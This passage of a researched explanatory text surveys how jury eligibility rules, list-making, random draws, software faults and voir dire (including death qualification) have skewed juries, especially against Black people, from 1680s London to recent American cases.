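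Strong's opinion still allowed states, however, to limit juries to men, landowners, or people with educational qualifications. In a region where most Black adults had recently been enslaved, a property or education test could exclude a large share of them without mentioning race.

Vague tests of character were even more useful to officials who wanted all-white juries. Delaware had no explicit racial bar in force by 1880, but its law told county officials to select "sober and judicious persons", and they had never selected a Black person. The state's chief justice said this was because most Black men in Delaware lacked the intelligence, experience or moral integrity to serve. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that explanation in *Neal v. Delaware* (1881) and held that the trial court should have thrown out the indictment and the jury panels.

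Other courts continued to accept such explanations, partly because defendants had to prove what officials had been thinking. *Jury Discrimination*, by the historian Christopher Waldrep, argues that the Supreme Court condemned open discrimination by legislatures but made discrimination by individual officials extremely hard to prove. In 1903 the Court upheld a Black man's conviction by an all-white jury in a South Carolina county where 80% of registered voters were Black, as the Equal Justice Initiative's *Unreliable Verdicts* recounts. *Racist Roots*, a history of the death penalty in North Carolina, describes a county that was 60% Black but where no Black person had ever been chosen for a jury. Prosecutors there dismissed Black candidates for lacking "good moral character or sufficient intelligence".

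Exclusion also continued through the way officials compiled jury lists, which required no eligibility rule. All-white juries convicted Black defendants too readily, and according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Race and the Jury*, they also refused to convict white people who had murdered, raped or assaulted Black people.

### Belief

The Edmunds Act of 1882 made belief an explicit ground for removing jurors. Congress aimed it at polygamy in Utah Territory, where most people were Mormon. In trials for polygamy or for "unlawful cohabitation" with more than one woman, either side could object to a juror who practised polygamy or who believed it was right. Prospective jurors had to answer questions on both points under oath, and the court rejected anyone who refused.

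Most Mormon men had only one wife, so a rule against practising polygamists would have left many of them eligible. The clause barring people who believed in polygamy excluded many more Mormons, because their church taught that it was a religious principle. This left the cases largely to juries of non-Mormons, many of whom strongly opposed the church.

Supporters made the serious argument that a juror who thinks God commands an act may refuse to convict anyone of it, however strong the evidence. The Supreme Court had already accepted this reasoning in *Miles v. United States* (1881), when it allowed a trial judge to exclude believers in polygamy.

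Prosecutors won only a handful of polygamy convictions in Utah in the twenty years after Congress first banned the practice in 1862. From the mid-1880s to the early 1890s they won about a thousand convictions, nearly all for unlawful cohabitation. The new jury rule probably contributed, but these totals cannot show how much, because the Edmunds Act also created the offence of unlawful cohabitation, which was far easier to prove than a secret marriage, and federal officials began to prosecute more aggressively.

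### Criminal record

At the time of Neal v. Delaware, Delaware's jury law limited service to qualified voters, which excluded paupers and people with felony convictions. The poverty rule is gone, but federal courts and many American states still exclude people with felony convictions, sometimes for life. The usual reasons given are that a serious offence shows a lack of honesty and that people who have been prosecuted will resent the prosecution.

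Honesty is relevant to a juror's work, but a felony conviction is a crude measure of it. A drug conviction from thirty years ago is weak evidence of whether someone will keep an oath today. The concern about resentment is a prediction about how people with felony convictions will vote, and legislatures rarely act on the opposite prediction by barring all crime victims.

The law professor Brian Kalt estimated in 2003 that felony exclusion rules barred more than 6% of American adults and about 30% of Black men from juries. A rule that never mentions race can therefore exclude a large share of Black people, whose presence changed verdicts in Florida. England's narrower rule bars people for life after the longest prison sentences, but most people who served shorter ones become eligible again after ten years.

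### Place

Most panels draw only on people who live in a defined area. The traditional justification is that neighbours understand local conditions and that the community affected should do the judging. Convenience can narrow the area further. The 1825 Act required English jurors to come from the whole county, but officials in Hertfordshire typically drew them from three or four parishes because travel from the others was difficult.

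The choice of trial district determines the population from which a court draws jurors, as the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers showed. A bystander had filmed the officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Because of the publicity, the courts moved the trial from Los Angeles County, where about 11% of residents were Black, to neighbouring Ventura County, where about 2% were. A jury with no Black members acquitted the officers on all but one charge, on which it could not agree. The following year, a federal jury in Los Angeles that included two Black members convicted two of the four officers.

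The federal charges were different and the prosecutors had learned from the first trial, so the change of district may not explain the different outcome. But changing the district reduced the expected number of Black people in a random pool of 100 from about eleven to about two before anyone questioned the candidates.

### Does the criterion track ability or the answer?

A designer can ask whether any proposed criterion selects people for their ability to do the task or for the answer they are likely to give. A requirement to understand the language of the proceedings mainly selects for ability. The belief clause of the Edmunds Act selected for the answer. Most criteria do some of both, so the designer needs to compare the two effects.

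Evaluating an eligibility rule starts with naming the ability members need and estimating how many of the excluded people lack it. Suppose a citizen panel will review an AI legal interpreter, and 100 of every 1,000 adults could not follow the technical briefings. Requiring members to have a university degree might exclude 90 of those 100, along with 510 people who could follow the briefings. These numbers are invented, but real ones could come from giving a sample of adults a trial briefing and checking what they understood.

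The same sample could then decide a few practice cases. If capable people without degrees read the founding text differently from graduates, the rule would change the panel's decisions as well as its competence. Clearer briefings or individual help might solve the original problem without that effect. A short comprehension exercise is another option if its questions and pass mark are public. Otherwise, officials could be free to decide who passes, as with a test for "sober and judicious" people.

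Willingness to follow the rules is the hardest case, because it is part of a juror's ability to serve and also indicates how they will decide. A juror who will not apply a valid law cannot do the job. But many people can apply a law they dislike, so the fair test is whether they would apply it, not whether they approve of it.

This justification is much weaker for a panel that must decide what a founding text means. In a dispute like the one over midnight gatherings, the panel has to decide what the charter's principles mean. Although a rule that members must "accept the charter's principles" sounds like a minimum qualification, whoever applied it could treat one reading as wrong and exclude people who held it before the panel had heard the case.

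## Making the list and drawing the names

Once the law defines who is eligible, someone has to list eligible people and decide which names to call. An official can pick the names, respected citizens or political parties can nominate people, or a lottery can draw names from public registers. Courts often combine these methods, for example by drawing lots from a list an official compiled by hand.

The federal court in Hartford, Connecticut, ran a fairly typical lottery around 1990, which Judge Daly described in *United States v. Osorio* (1992). The court's clerk asked 84 towns for their voter lists, and either the town or the clerk picked 10% of the names at random. Staff at Yale University's computer centre entered about 68,000 names into a database called the master wheel. About twice a year a program drew 1,500 of them, and the clerk posted each person a questionnaire. The clerk sorted the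 respondents into qualified, unqualified and uncertain, and a judge reviewed the sorting. The qualified people formed a second wheel, from which the program drew names whenever the court needed jurors. Registrars, a clerk, programmers and a judge handled the names, and a mistake by any of them could change the pool.

### Capturing the sheriff's office

In seventeenth-century London, the citizens elected two sheriffs each year, and the sheriffs chose the men for each jury panel without a lottery. In 1681 both sheriffs were Whigs, members of the party opposed to the court of Charles II.

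That July the government arrested the Earl of Shaftesbury, the leading Whig, for high treason. As a peer he was entitled to a trial by other peers, but a grand jury of commoners from the county of the alleged offence had to indict him first. Unless prosecutors found evidence from elsewhere, that county would be London. *Selecting the Grand Jury* (1997) reports that the sheriffs there had been openly packing panels with their own supporters. The prosecution's best hope was that the judges had the power to replace the sheriffs' choices. The philosopher John Locke wrote a tract on whether they did.

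The panel that met on 24 November included two Whig merchants, Thomas Papillon and John Dubois. Their names appear in *The Proceed against the Right Honourable the Earl of Shaftsbury*, a pamphlet from that year. The jurors marked the charge "ignoramus" ("we do not know"), and Shaftesbury went free.

The Crown responded by taking over the office that chose the jurors. On Midsummer Day 1682 the citizens met to elect new sheriffs, and Papillon and Dubois were candidates. Witnesses later told the House of Commons that the outgoing sheriffs had judged the two men the winners on a show of hands, but the other side then demanded a poll. The Lord Mayor, Sir John Moore, supported the Crown. According to a newsletter transcribed on Folgerpedia, the Folger Shakespeare Library's online encyclopedia, Moore and five aldermen spent three hours with the King to report on the election. Moore declared Dudley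 North and Peter Rich elected instead, and they took office in September with militia in the Guildhall.

When the Whigs sued Moore, they also named the new sheriffs, North and Rich, as parties to keep them from choosing the jury. A letter published by British History Online explains that a sheriff with a stake in a case could not choose its jury. The Crown prosecuted the two previous sheriffs and twelve other people for riot at the election, and a jury convicted them (*The tryal of Tho. Pilkington*, 1683).

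In June 1683 the judges declared the City's charter forfeit, which let the King appoint the sheriffs. In July a jury that North and Rich had chosen convicted Lord William Russell, another Whig leader, of treason. Russell had objected that some jurors owned no freehold land, but the judges overruled him. In November, under the next pair of sheriffs, a jury convicted the republican writer Algernon Sidney. The government executed both men.

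The change of sheriffs may not fully explain the change in results. By 1683 the government had informers who described a plot to kill the King, and opinion had turned against the Whigs. But both parties clearly thought the choice of jurors was worth fighting over.

After the revolution of 1688, Parliament complained in the English *Bill of Rights*, which British History Online reproduces, that "partial, corrupt and unqualified persons" had served on juries, including men without freeholds in treason trials. It declared that jurors ought to be "duly" chosen and that jurors in treason trials ought to be freeholders, but it did not define "duly", and sheriffs kept their power to choose. Parliament has since repealed the provision about freeholders, so only the provision that jurors ought to be "duly" chosen remains in the current text of the *Bill of Rights* (2015).

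### Bentham and the special jury

By 1800 the government had a quieter way to get friendly jurors. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked it in *The Elements of the Art of Packing, as Applied to Special Juries*, which he wrote in 1809 but which did not go on sale until 1821. He wrote it in response to a newspaper report that 26 printers and publishers faced prosecution for libel over a single pamphlet. He had assumed that each jury was a new group of people chosen more or less by lot, but found that this was not true in such cases.

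Special juries consisted of wealthier men and heard important civil cases and many political prosecutions. An officer of the court (in the King's Bench, the master of the Crown Office) nominated 48 men. Each side struck out 12, and the first 12 of the remaining 24 to appear in court served. The defendant could remove the least favorable names but had no say in choosing the 48.

Bentham thought a judge could control such a jury under four conditions. The judge needed the power to appoint jurors, which he had through an officer who depended on him. The post had to pay well enough that a juror would fear losing it. The judge also needed a way to remove jurors, and outsiders had to be unable to see how the system worked.

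Jurors earned a guinea (just over a pound) per case and might hear several cases in a day. The officer could dismiss a juror by not nominating him again, so nobody had to offer a bribe or make a threat. A juror who wanted to keep earning the fee could work out which verdicts to avoid. The arrangement also went unnoticed because the government needed it only in the few cases it cared about.

Repeat service was central to the scheme. Bentham compared the old way of packing a jury to hunting wood pigeons and the new way to taking birds from a dovecote. Regular jurors also came to know the judge, and a friendly look from him could win over the leading juror, whom the others would follow. Bentham concluded that a judge sitting alone was better than a jury secretly in the government's pay.

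Bentham proposed that jurors still be paid, but from a separate fund, so that they would no longer depend on the same people for their pay. He also wanted half of each special jury to come from lower down the social scale, a new way of forming the list, and rules to stop either party from knowing its jurors in advance. Bentham was writing polemic and did not compare the verdicts of special and ordinary juries, so his book is good evidence of the incentives but not of how many convictions they produced.

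Hansard records that Parliament debated the practice on 28 May 1823. John Hunt, who published a radical newspaper and had faced libel charges, complained in a petition that he had watched the master go through a book of many thousand names and pick whichever he liked. The master considered only men marked "Esquire", a label that parish constables had applied inconsistently. Hunt asked him to draw the names by ballot instead. The master refused, although he admitted that his method would let him choose unfairly if he wanted to.

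Joseph Hume, the member who presented the petition, quoted a judge named Bayley as saying that the law let the master select jurors and that if selecting meant packing, the master had a right to pack. Hume rejected that reading. A defender of the master replied that the master opened the book at random, knew almost nobody in it and looked for men described as merchants. The master had once passed over a "rag-merchant" in favour of someone who sounded more respectable. The Attorney General said he could not imagine a more impartial system and challenged the critics to name a case in which the Crown had interfered.

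The story of the rag-merchant weakened this defence. An honest master who preferred respectable merchants would still have produced juries of them, and they might well have disapproved of radical newspapers. A selection rule can skew a panel even if the person applying it has no interest in the verdict.

Another member read out an account from 1777 by the radical John Horne Tooke, who had watched officials choose the jury for his own libel trial. Whenever an unwelcome name came up, a sheriff's officer would say that the man was dead, retired or bankrupt. The officer reported one tobacconist dead, but Tooke bought his snuff from the man and got him put back on the list. The government's solicitor then struck him off.

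Two years after the debate, the Juries Act 1825 required the officer to draw the 48 names by ballot, so he could no longer choose them himself. But the Act also wrote the existing skew towards the wealthy into law by confining special juries to esquires, men of higher rank, bankers and merchants.

### Nomination by citizens and parties

Nomination takes the choice away from a single official. In the American "key man" system, jury commissioners asked prominent local people, the key men, to suggest suitable jurors. Even conscientious key men mostly suggested people they knew, who tended to resemble them. Federal courts used the system until 1968, when Congress required them to select jurors at random from a fair cross-section of the community.

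German law requires a two-thirds vote of the local council to approve a list of potential lay judges. The list must contain at least twice as many names as the courts need. The council displays it for a week so that people can object to anyone ineligible, and a committee that includes a judge then makes the final choice, also by a two-thirds vote. One party rarely controls two-thirds of a council, so it usually has to accept some of its rivals' nominees. People without party connections have nobody to bargain for them, which probably helps explain why older, well-educated civil servants are overrepresented on the bench.

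Lay judges who serve for years and hope for another term also have a reason to please those who reappoint them, as Bentham's guinea men did, if those people care about their verdicts. A court can weaken this influence by controlling which judges hear which cases. Gothenburg schedules its lay judges in advance, so a political party can influence who serves but cannot choose who hears a particular defendant's case. The judges' party affiliations are also on record, so economists could measure their effect, which was impossible with the unrecorded sympathies of the guinea men.

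### Altered rolls and coloured tickets

Alabama, like Delaware, had a vague character test for jurors. Its law required each county's jury commission to list men with a reputation for honesty, intelligence and sound judgment. In Jackson County, 666 of the 8,801 men over 21 were Black, but witnesses in their seventies could not remember a Black person ever serving on a jury. A grand jury there indicted nine Black youths for rape in 1931, and one of them, Clarence Norris, challenged how the county had chosen the grand jury.

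Chief Justice Hughes described the commission's procedure in *Norris v. Alabama* (1935). The clerk first compiled a broad preliminary list from voter, polling and tax records, and marked "col." after the names of Black men. The commissioners then chose the final roll with the help of men from each precinct. One commissioner testified that nobody was excluded because of race. When a lawyer asked whether he had ever rejected a Black man for his age, health, character or criminal record, he said no, and explained that Black men were "never discussed".

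The roll that the county produced in court contained the names of six Black men, each at the end of a precinct's list. On the orders of a later commission, its clerk had drawn red lines below the old entries so that new ones could go underneath. An expert testified that someone had written the six names over the red lines, which meant that they were added after the roll was finished. The state offered no contrary evidence, but the trial judge would not presume that anyone had committed a crime. The Supreme Court justices examined the books themselves and disagreed with him.

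Norris's trial took place in Morgan County, where the clerk had seen about 2,500 people called for jury service, none of them Black. Witnesses named nearly 200 Black residents who they said were qualified. The Court reversed the conviction and held that general assurances from officials could not rebut such evidence.

Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, added a random draw without giving up control. Its commissioners chose names from the tax records and printed white people's names on white tickets and Black people's on yellow ones. A judge drew tickets from a box and passed them through a sheriff to a clerk, who "arranged" them and typed the list. In *Avery v. Georgia*, Chief Justice Vinson (1953) considered a panel of 60 from this process, all of them white. Figures in a separate opinion by Justice Stanley Reed show where Black residents dropped out:

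| Stage | Black share |
|---|---|
| County population | 24% |
| Tax records | 14% |
| Jury list chosen by the commissioners | 5% |
| Panel of 60 | 0% |

The judge testified that he had drawn the tickets fairly, and he may have. With a list that was 5% Black, a fair draw of 60 names would include no Black people about 4% of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the commissioners' list. A random selection from the tax records would have given them about 3,100 Black names, but they had 1,115. The tickets were the most visible part of the scheme, but most of the exclusion happened earlier, when the commissioners made the list.

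The Court did not require Avery to prove which official had discriminated. The white and yellow tickets created the opportunity and the panel was all white, so the state had to provide an innocent explanation, and it had none. Georgia's supreme court had criticised the tickets in 1952, but the county kept using them, including in a February 1953 drawing that the U.S. Supreme Court later described.

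### Software that dropped whole districts

In Hartford the source list was public and the draw was random, but for about three years the court sent no questionnaires to its two largest cities, Hartford and New Britain. Those cities had about a sixth of the area's population but 63% of its Black adults and 68% of its Hispanic adults. The resulting jury wheel was 3.1% Black and 0.8% Hispanic, while the area's adults were 6.3% Black and 5.1% Hispanic.

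The fault came to light because lawyers asked why so few Black and Hispanic people were serving on grand juries, according to Time magazine. The court let both sides in Luis Colon Osorio's case inspect the questionnaires. A count by town showed that none of the 4,631 questionnaires had gone to either city, although the database held about 5,500 Hartford names. The man who ran the database testified that the Hartford names had been left out by chance, but the odds against that were more than 10¹⁷⁴ to one. Daly dismissed the indictment.

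The Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Jackman* (1995) reports the explanation that later emerged. The "d" at the end of "Hartford" had ended up in a field where the computer read it as "deceased", so the program treated everyone in the city as dead. New Britain's list had reached the computer centre on paper, and nobody ever explained why the staff did not enter it.

The first repair also failed. The court built a new wheel that included both cities, but the jury clerk kept using up the names already in her computer. For Gary Jackman's trial in 1993, she took 78 of these older names and only 22 from the new wheel. The people who came to court included one Hispanic person and no Black people, and the appeals court reversed Jackman's conviction.

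In Allen County, Indiana, several small faults in the court's program combined to keep some residents of Wayne Township, home to three-quarters of the county's Black adults, out of the draw. The program, written in 1980, divided the voter list into blocks of names and picked one voter from each. It rounded the block size down, for example from 21.24 names to 21, which made slightly too many blocks and so selected slightly too many people. It then gave the selected people the random numbers they needed to be eligible for the draw, but stopped at 10,000. Because it worked through the townships alphabetically, everyone it cut off lived in Wayne, the last one.

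For years this affected only about 500 people annually, because the court asked for 10,000 names. Then the court began to ask for more, and the program cut off 2,693 people in 1995 and 4,364 in 1996, or 87% of those it had selected from Wayne Township. That year a jury recommended a death sentence for Zolo Agona Azania, who had objected to the jury pool beforehand and lost. His expert estimated that the pool was 4.4% Black instead of 8.5%. The trial judge learned of the problem after the sentencing but did not tell Azania. Justice Boehm overturned the sentence in *Zolo Agona Azania v. State* (2002), but noted that the same faults would not have justified reversal in an ordinary case.

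Kent County, Michigan, had a similar fault in 2001. In *A note from Tom Munsterman*, the jury specialist explains that its list was in order of zip code and the program drew only from the first quarter. Most of the county's Black residents lived in zip codes further down the list. The error lasted 15 months, according to the Michigan Courts' *Jury Selection*, a guide for judges, and a local newspaper made it public. Michigan's supreme court refused one defendant a new trial over it, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld relief for another in *Garcia-Dorantes v. Warren* (2015).

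| Court | Years | People affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | About 1989–1992 | Everyone in two cities, including 5,500 people already in the database | Defence lawyers asked about the lack of minority jurors |
| Allen County | 1980–1996 | About 500 a year at first, 4,364 in 1996 | Azania challenged the system after his sentencing |
| Kent County | 2001–2002 | Three-quarters of the list | A newspaper reported it |

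None of these cases produced evidence of intent, but all three faults mainly affected minority residents. This is largely because of segregation. Dropping a block from a list sorted by place removes a neighbourhood, and neighbourhoods often differ by race. In Allen and Kent counties, the same cut would have done little harm if the program had shuffled the whole list first. The cases also show how deliberate tampering could be hidden, since a programmer who wanted to exclude Wayne Township could have written the same code and called it a mistake.

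The Appeal's *Eradicating bias from jury selection is only half the battle* describes such faults as a recurring problem in courts across the United States. The federal court for the Southern District of New York (2021) acknowledged that a technical error had left some voters in four counties off its jury wheel because their mailing addresses differed from their voting addresses.

### Old addresses, silence and low pay

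A court can also lose potential jurors to undelivered mail, even when its software works correctly. Judges at the federal court in Detroit found that far more letters came back as undeliverable from zip codes with many minority residents. Starting in May 2013, the court sent another letter to the same zip code whenever one came back, as Hulett (2013) reported in *Detroit federal court officials look to improve jury diversity*.

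Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court sends 1,000 letters to each of two districts, and 5% come back undelivered from the first and 25% from the second. The letters reach 950 people in the first district and 750 in the second, or 79% as many. If the court replaces each returned letter once and the replacements fail at the same rates, the totals rise to about 998 and 938, and the second district's total is then 94% of the first's. But the replacements that arrive go to people with current addresses, so people who move often remain less likely to serve.

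Merging registers reaches people whom a single list misses. In 2005 the Indiana Supreme Court approved a statewide list built from driver and tax records. Staff removed duplicates and people who had died, had moved away or were too young, then checked the addresses against postal data. The final list had 4,503,032 records, equal to 99.93% of the number of adults counted in the state in the 2000 census. That percentage can overstate coverage, because a record for someone who has left Indiana can offset a resident who is missing. A better check would be to count how many people in a separate sample of residents are on the list.

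When people ignore a summons, the court can replace them with neighbours who reply. This keeps the balance between districts but still selects for people who are willing and able to come. Sending reminders to the people first summoned avoids this, but takes more time and staff.

Some people stay away because they cannot afford to serve. American federal courts pay jurors $50 a day, and California's state courts have traditionally paid $15 a day, starting on the second day. Neither replaces a day's wages. In 2022 San Francisco began a pilot called Be The Jury, which paid $100 a day to people with low or moderate incomes who served in criminal trials. About four-fifths of the participants said they could not have served without it.

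This evidence is encouraging, but it relies on what people said after accepting the money. A stronger test would offer the higher rate to a random half of the people summoned and compare who turned up. Paying jurors does not recreate the system that Bentham attacked, as long as everyone on the same terms gets the same amount and a lottery decides who serves, because a juror whom the court will probably never call again has no future fees to protect.

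### Choosing a method and keeping its records

The best argument for letting an official pick is that some panels need unusual knowledge. A merchant could follow a dispute about shipping insurance more easily than most people, so there was a reasonable case for special juries in commercial trials. But even an honest official cannot prove he was fair. He should have to keep the full list he chose from, his reason for passing over each name, and a record of how often each panel member has served and for what pay. Tooke caught the sheriff's officer only because he happened to know the tobacconist. If the officer had been required to write down his reasons, anyone could have checked whether the tobacconist was dead.

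Nomination tends to find people willing to do the work, and parties that watch one another may catch abuses that a single official would hide. Nomination suits panels whose members serve long terms and need training. The records should show who nominated each person, which nominees the committee rejected, who served again and how the court assigned people to cases. If the assignments aren't recorded, a party with only its fair share of members could steer them towards the cases it cares about without being noticed.

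A lottery from merged registers is the best default for a panel that is meant to check officials, because no official or party chooses the individual members. It needs more records than the other methods, since much of the work happens on a computer. The court should keep a dated copy of each register, the program and its settings, and the number of names from each district before and after every step. It should also count returned letters, unanswered summonses and excuses by district. It can publish the counts while keeping the names confidential. A yearly routine also helps. Under the Indiana Supreme Court's *In re Annual Master List for Jury Pool Assembly*, officials repeat the merging process and certify a new list around 1 September each year.

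A count by district needs no advanced statistics. About 5,500 of the 68,000 names in the wheel were from Hartford, so a fair draw of 1,500 would have included roughly 120 Hartford residents. If the clerk had sorted the first batch of questionnaires by town before mailing them, Hartford's absence would have been obvious that day.

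## Questioning candidates and removing them for cause

People who reach a courtroom after the draw must still get through voir dire. Each side has a limited number of peremptory challenges, but removals for cause are unlimited. A rule about what counts as cause can therefore exclude every member of a group from every trial of a certain kind.

### What counts as cause

In an American trial, the judge usually starts by describing the case and asking all the prospective jurors a few questions, such as whether they know the parties or have a reason they could not be fair. Those who answer yes then explain why, often out of the others' hearing. Federal judges typically ask most of the questions, while many state courts let the lawyers ask more of them.

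A judge can remove a candidate who is legally ineligible, who has a family or financial tie to the case, or whose state of mind would prevent a decision based on the evidence and the law. Eligibility and ties are mostly matters of fact, but to assess a state of mind, the judge has to interpret a few answers from a stranger. Appeals courts seldom overturn the judge's decision because they never saw the candidate.

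An answer that raises doubt about a candidate's impartiality need not lead to removal. Suppose a candidate says she would believe a police officer over any other witness. The judge may explain that jurors must weigh all testimony by the same standard, then ask whether she could do that. If she promises to, the judge may keep her. Lawyers call this rehabilitation. It gives the judge a good deal of influence over who serves. A judge who coaxed promises out of candidates who trust the police, but quickly excused those who distrust them, would skew the jury without making any ruling that looked wrong.

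### Short questions, long questions and promises to be fair

In *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, Salerno, Campbell and colleagues (2021) tested these practices in three online experiments with 2,041 people. Each experiment used a different civil case, including one involving a missed medical diagnosis. Before reading the case, some participants answered a short set of questions about their legal experience and whether they thought they were biased. Others answered a longer set about their attitudes to lawsuits, the parties and the relevant laws, and some answered none.

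Most answers to the longer set of questions predicted verdicts or damages, while answers to the short set and demographic details predicted neither. Some participants also went through rehabilitation. They described themselves as less biased afterward, but their attitudes influenced their decisions no less than before.

Rehabilitation can still affect jurors. In *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making* (Crocker and Kovera, 2010), a judge questioned mock jurors, who then watched a trial on video. Rehabilitation changed their attitudes to the insanity defence and lowered their ratings of the defendant's guilt. But lower ratings are not necessarily fairer, so this is weak evidence that a promise to be fair removes bias.

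Salerno and colleagues conclude that lawyers need the chance to ask about specific attitudes. However, their experiments varied the questions but not who asked them, so a judge who asked the same questions might learn just as much. Lawyers know the evidence better and can guess which attitudes will matter, but each side wants favourable jurors rather than neutral ones and will use the answers to plan its peremptory challenges. A reasonable compromise is for both sides to submit detailed questions for the judge to ask.

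### Death qualification from Witherspoon to Witt

In most American states with the death penalty, the jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty. If it convicts, it hears more evidence and chooses the sentence. Courts remove candidates who could not vote for death, a practice called death qualification. Because the same jury usually decides both questions, removing these candidates also keeps them from deciding guilt, even if they could judge it fairly.

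Before 1968, courts commonly removed any prospective juror who opposed the death penalty. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because this practice had produced a jury "uncommonly willing to condemn a man to die". After the ruling, courts could remove people for their views on the death penalty only if they made it "unmistakably clear" that they would always vote against death or that those views would keep them from judging guilt impartially. Witherspoon had also argued that juries chosen the old way convict too readily. The Court found the three early studies he cited too weak to prove this, but left the question open for better evidence.

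*Wainwright v. Witt* (1985) loosened the standard by letting judges remove people whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their performance as jurors, even if their answers were not unmistakably clear. *Death Qualification After Wainwright v. Witt and Lockhart v. McCree* (Thompson, 1989) explains how this changed who bears the risk of error when candidates are unsure or contradict themselves. Under *Witherspoon* these candidates stayed, so the state bore the risk and might get a juror who would refuse to apply the law. *Witt* made them easier to remove, which shifted more of the risk to the defendant.

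### The experiment with a videotaped murder trial

*The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict* (Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth, 1984) tested whether the excluded people would have judged guilt differently. The researchers recruited adults eligible for jury service in two California counties, mostly through newspaper advertisements. A telephone interviewer asked each person whether they would ever consider voting for death, and whether they could decide guilt fairly knowing that a conviction might lead to a death sentence. The researchers left out people who said they could not decide fairly, since no court would seat them. Of the 288 people who remained, 258 qualified for a capital jury and 30 would be excluded only because they would never impose death.

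All participants watched a two-and-a-half-hour re-enactment of a real trial over a stabbing outside a bar. The defendant admitted holding the knife but said the victim had attacked him with a razor and run onto the blade. Participants voted privately, and most then deliberated for an hour in juries of twelve and voted again.

| Vote | Qualified, before | Excludable, before | Qualified, after | Excludable, after |
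|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | 22% (57) | 47% (14) | 14% (27) | 34% (10) |
| Manslaughter | 49% (126) | 27% (8) | 68% (134) | 48% (14) |
| Murder | 29% (75) | 27% (8) | 18% (36) | 17% (5) |

Before deliberating, 78% of the qualified people voted to convict the defendant of some offence, compared with 53% of the excludable people. The smaller group had only 30 people, so a rough 95% interval for this gap runs from 6 to 43 points. Both groups moved towards conviction after deliberating, but a gap of about 21 points remained. The two groups chose murder about equally often, so nearly all the disagreement between them was over whether to acquit or convict of manslaughter.

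Qualified and excludable people both said they would need to be about 86% sure before convicting, so the difference between them probably came from how they judged the evidence. Qualified people rated a police eyewitness's believability at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while excludable people rated it at 4.2.

Members of juries with two to four excludable people also remembered slightly more of the evidence than members of all-qualified juries, answering 9.2 of 14 questions correctly instead of 8.5. Cowan and colleagues dropped one all-qualified jury because a member who had recently starred in an amateur production of *Twelve Angry Men* dominated the discussion with arguments from the play.

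The individual gap is large, but its effect on the average jury is modest. Suppose 15% of the people who could judge guilt fairly would never impose death, which is within the 11 to 17% that surveys have found. At the rates in the experiment, an average jury of twelve would start with 3.1 votes to acquit if these people stayed and 2.7 if they were removed. The bigger change is that a death-qualified jury would include none of them, while about 86% of ordinary juries would include at least one if lawyers struck nobody. This matters where verdicts must be unanimous, because one determined juror can prevent a conviction.

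### Lockhart v. McCree

Ardia McCree was tried in Arkansas for killing a shop owner during a robbery. The judge removed eight candidates who said they could never vote for the death penalty, a practice called death qualification. The jury convicted McCree but sentenced him to life imprisonment, so the removals affected only the verdict, which they were not meant to affect. Two lower federal courts accepted that death qualification had made his jury more likely to convict.

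In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to three. Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion first criticised the research. Only six of McCree's fifteen studies tried to measure how removing jurors who would never impose death affects decisions on guilt, and the Court had already found three of those inadequate in 1968. The other three did not use real jurors in real trials, and two of them included no deliberation. Rehnquist accepted that the experiment by Cowan and colleagues had separated out people who could not judge guilt fairly, but said that none of the other studies had. The separation mattered because about 37% of the people who would never impose death had also said they could not be fair on guilt.

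Thompson, one of the experimenters, replied that the Court had dismissed the studies one at a time, even though their strength lay in their agreement. One of the three early studies interviewed real jurors in Chicago and New York about their first votes and found the same pattern as the simulations. Three further studies also screened out people who could not judge guilt fairly. The researchers have the stronger argument about the direction of the effect, but the Court was right that none of the experiments showed how often a verdict would have changed.

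The Court then assumed that the studies were correct and upheld death qualification anyway. It held that the requirement of a fair cross-section applies to the pool, not to the final jury. The Court added that even if the requirement did apply to juries, people who share an attitude that would stop them doing part of a juror's job are not a protected group like women or Black people. Their attitude is within their control, and they can still serve in other trials. Rehnquist also held that a jury is impartial if each member will follow the law, whatever the mix of opinions. He argued that the same twelve people could have been drawn by luck, and that judges could not balance every jury between Democrats and Republicans or young and old.

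Thompson answered that many juries have no Republicans by chance, but this would not entitle a state to ban them. McCree had not asked for balanced juries, only for the state to stop removing people who tended to favour the defence. This reply seems right, because a random draw favours neither side over many trials, whereas a fixed exclusion can favour the same side every time.

The best argument for the Court's result is practical. Arkansas wanted one jury to decide both guilt and sentence, partly to avoid presenting the same evidence twice. A single jury could also help defendants, because jurors with lingering doubts about guilt might be less willing to impose death. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought separate juries would add little burden, because few trials are capital and fewer still reach sentencing.

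Death qualification also gives prosecutors a way to influence the jury, since they decide whether to seek death. A prosecutor could announce a capital case, get a jury more likely to convict, and drop the request for death after the verdict. The majority declined to consider this tactic because the state had not used it against McCree.

### Who loses a seat

Rehnquist saw little danger that states would use death qualification to skew juries arbitrarily. Later research has found that its effects differ greatly by race and sex, whatever the intention. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* describes two sets of capital trials.

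| County | Trials | Removed by death qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Wake, North Carolina | 11 jury selections, 2008–2019 | 27% of Black candidates, 12% of white candidates, 36% of Black women |
| Duval, Florida | 12 trials, 2010–2018 | Over 40% of Black women, 16% of white men |

These differences arise largely because Black Americans, and Black women especially, are more likely to oppose the death penalty. The number of trials is small, but Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification* cites an older survey that also found the practice would exclude a larger share of Black people (about 25%) than white people (about 15%).

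The gap extends beyond capital cases. The Death Penalty Information Center also cites a study of 1,300 felony trials in North Carolina, in which judges were 30% more likely to remove candidates of colour for cause than white candidates.

Such figures have not yet helped defendants much. David Sparre, on death row in Florida, used the Duval County study to challenge his sentence. In December 2025 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that he brought the claim too late and would have lost anyway, because only his jury pool had to be a fair cross-section. Nahoum (2026) argues that Lockhart was wrong even under the U.S. Supreme Court's own test for a fair cross-section, and that modern evidence shows a violation of the right to an impartial jury. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group that campaigns against death qualification, makes a similar case about race and religion.

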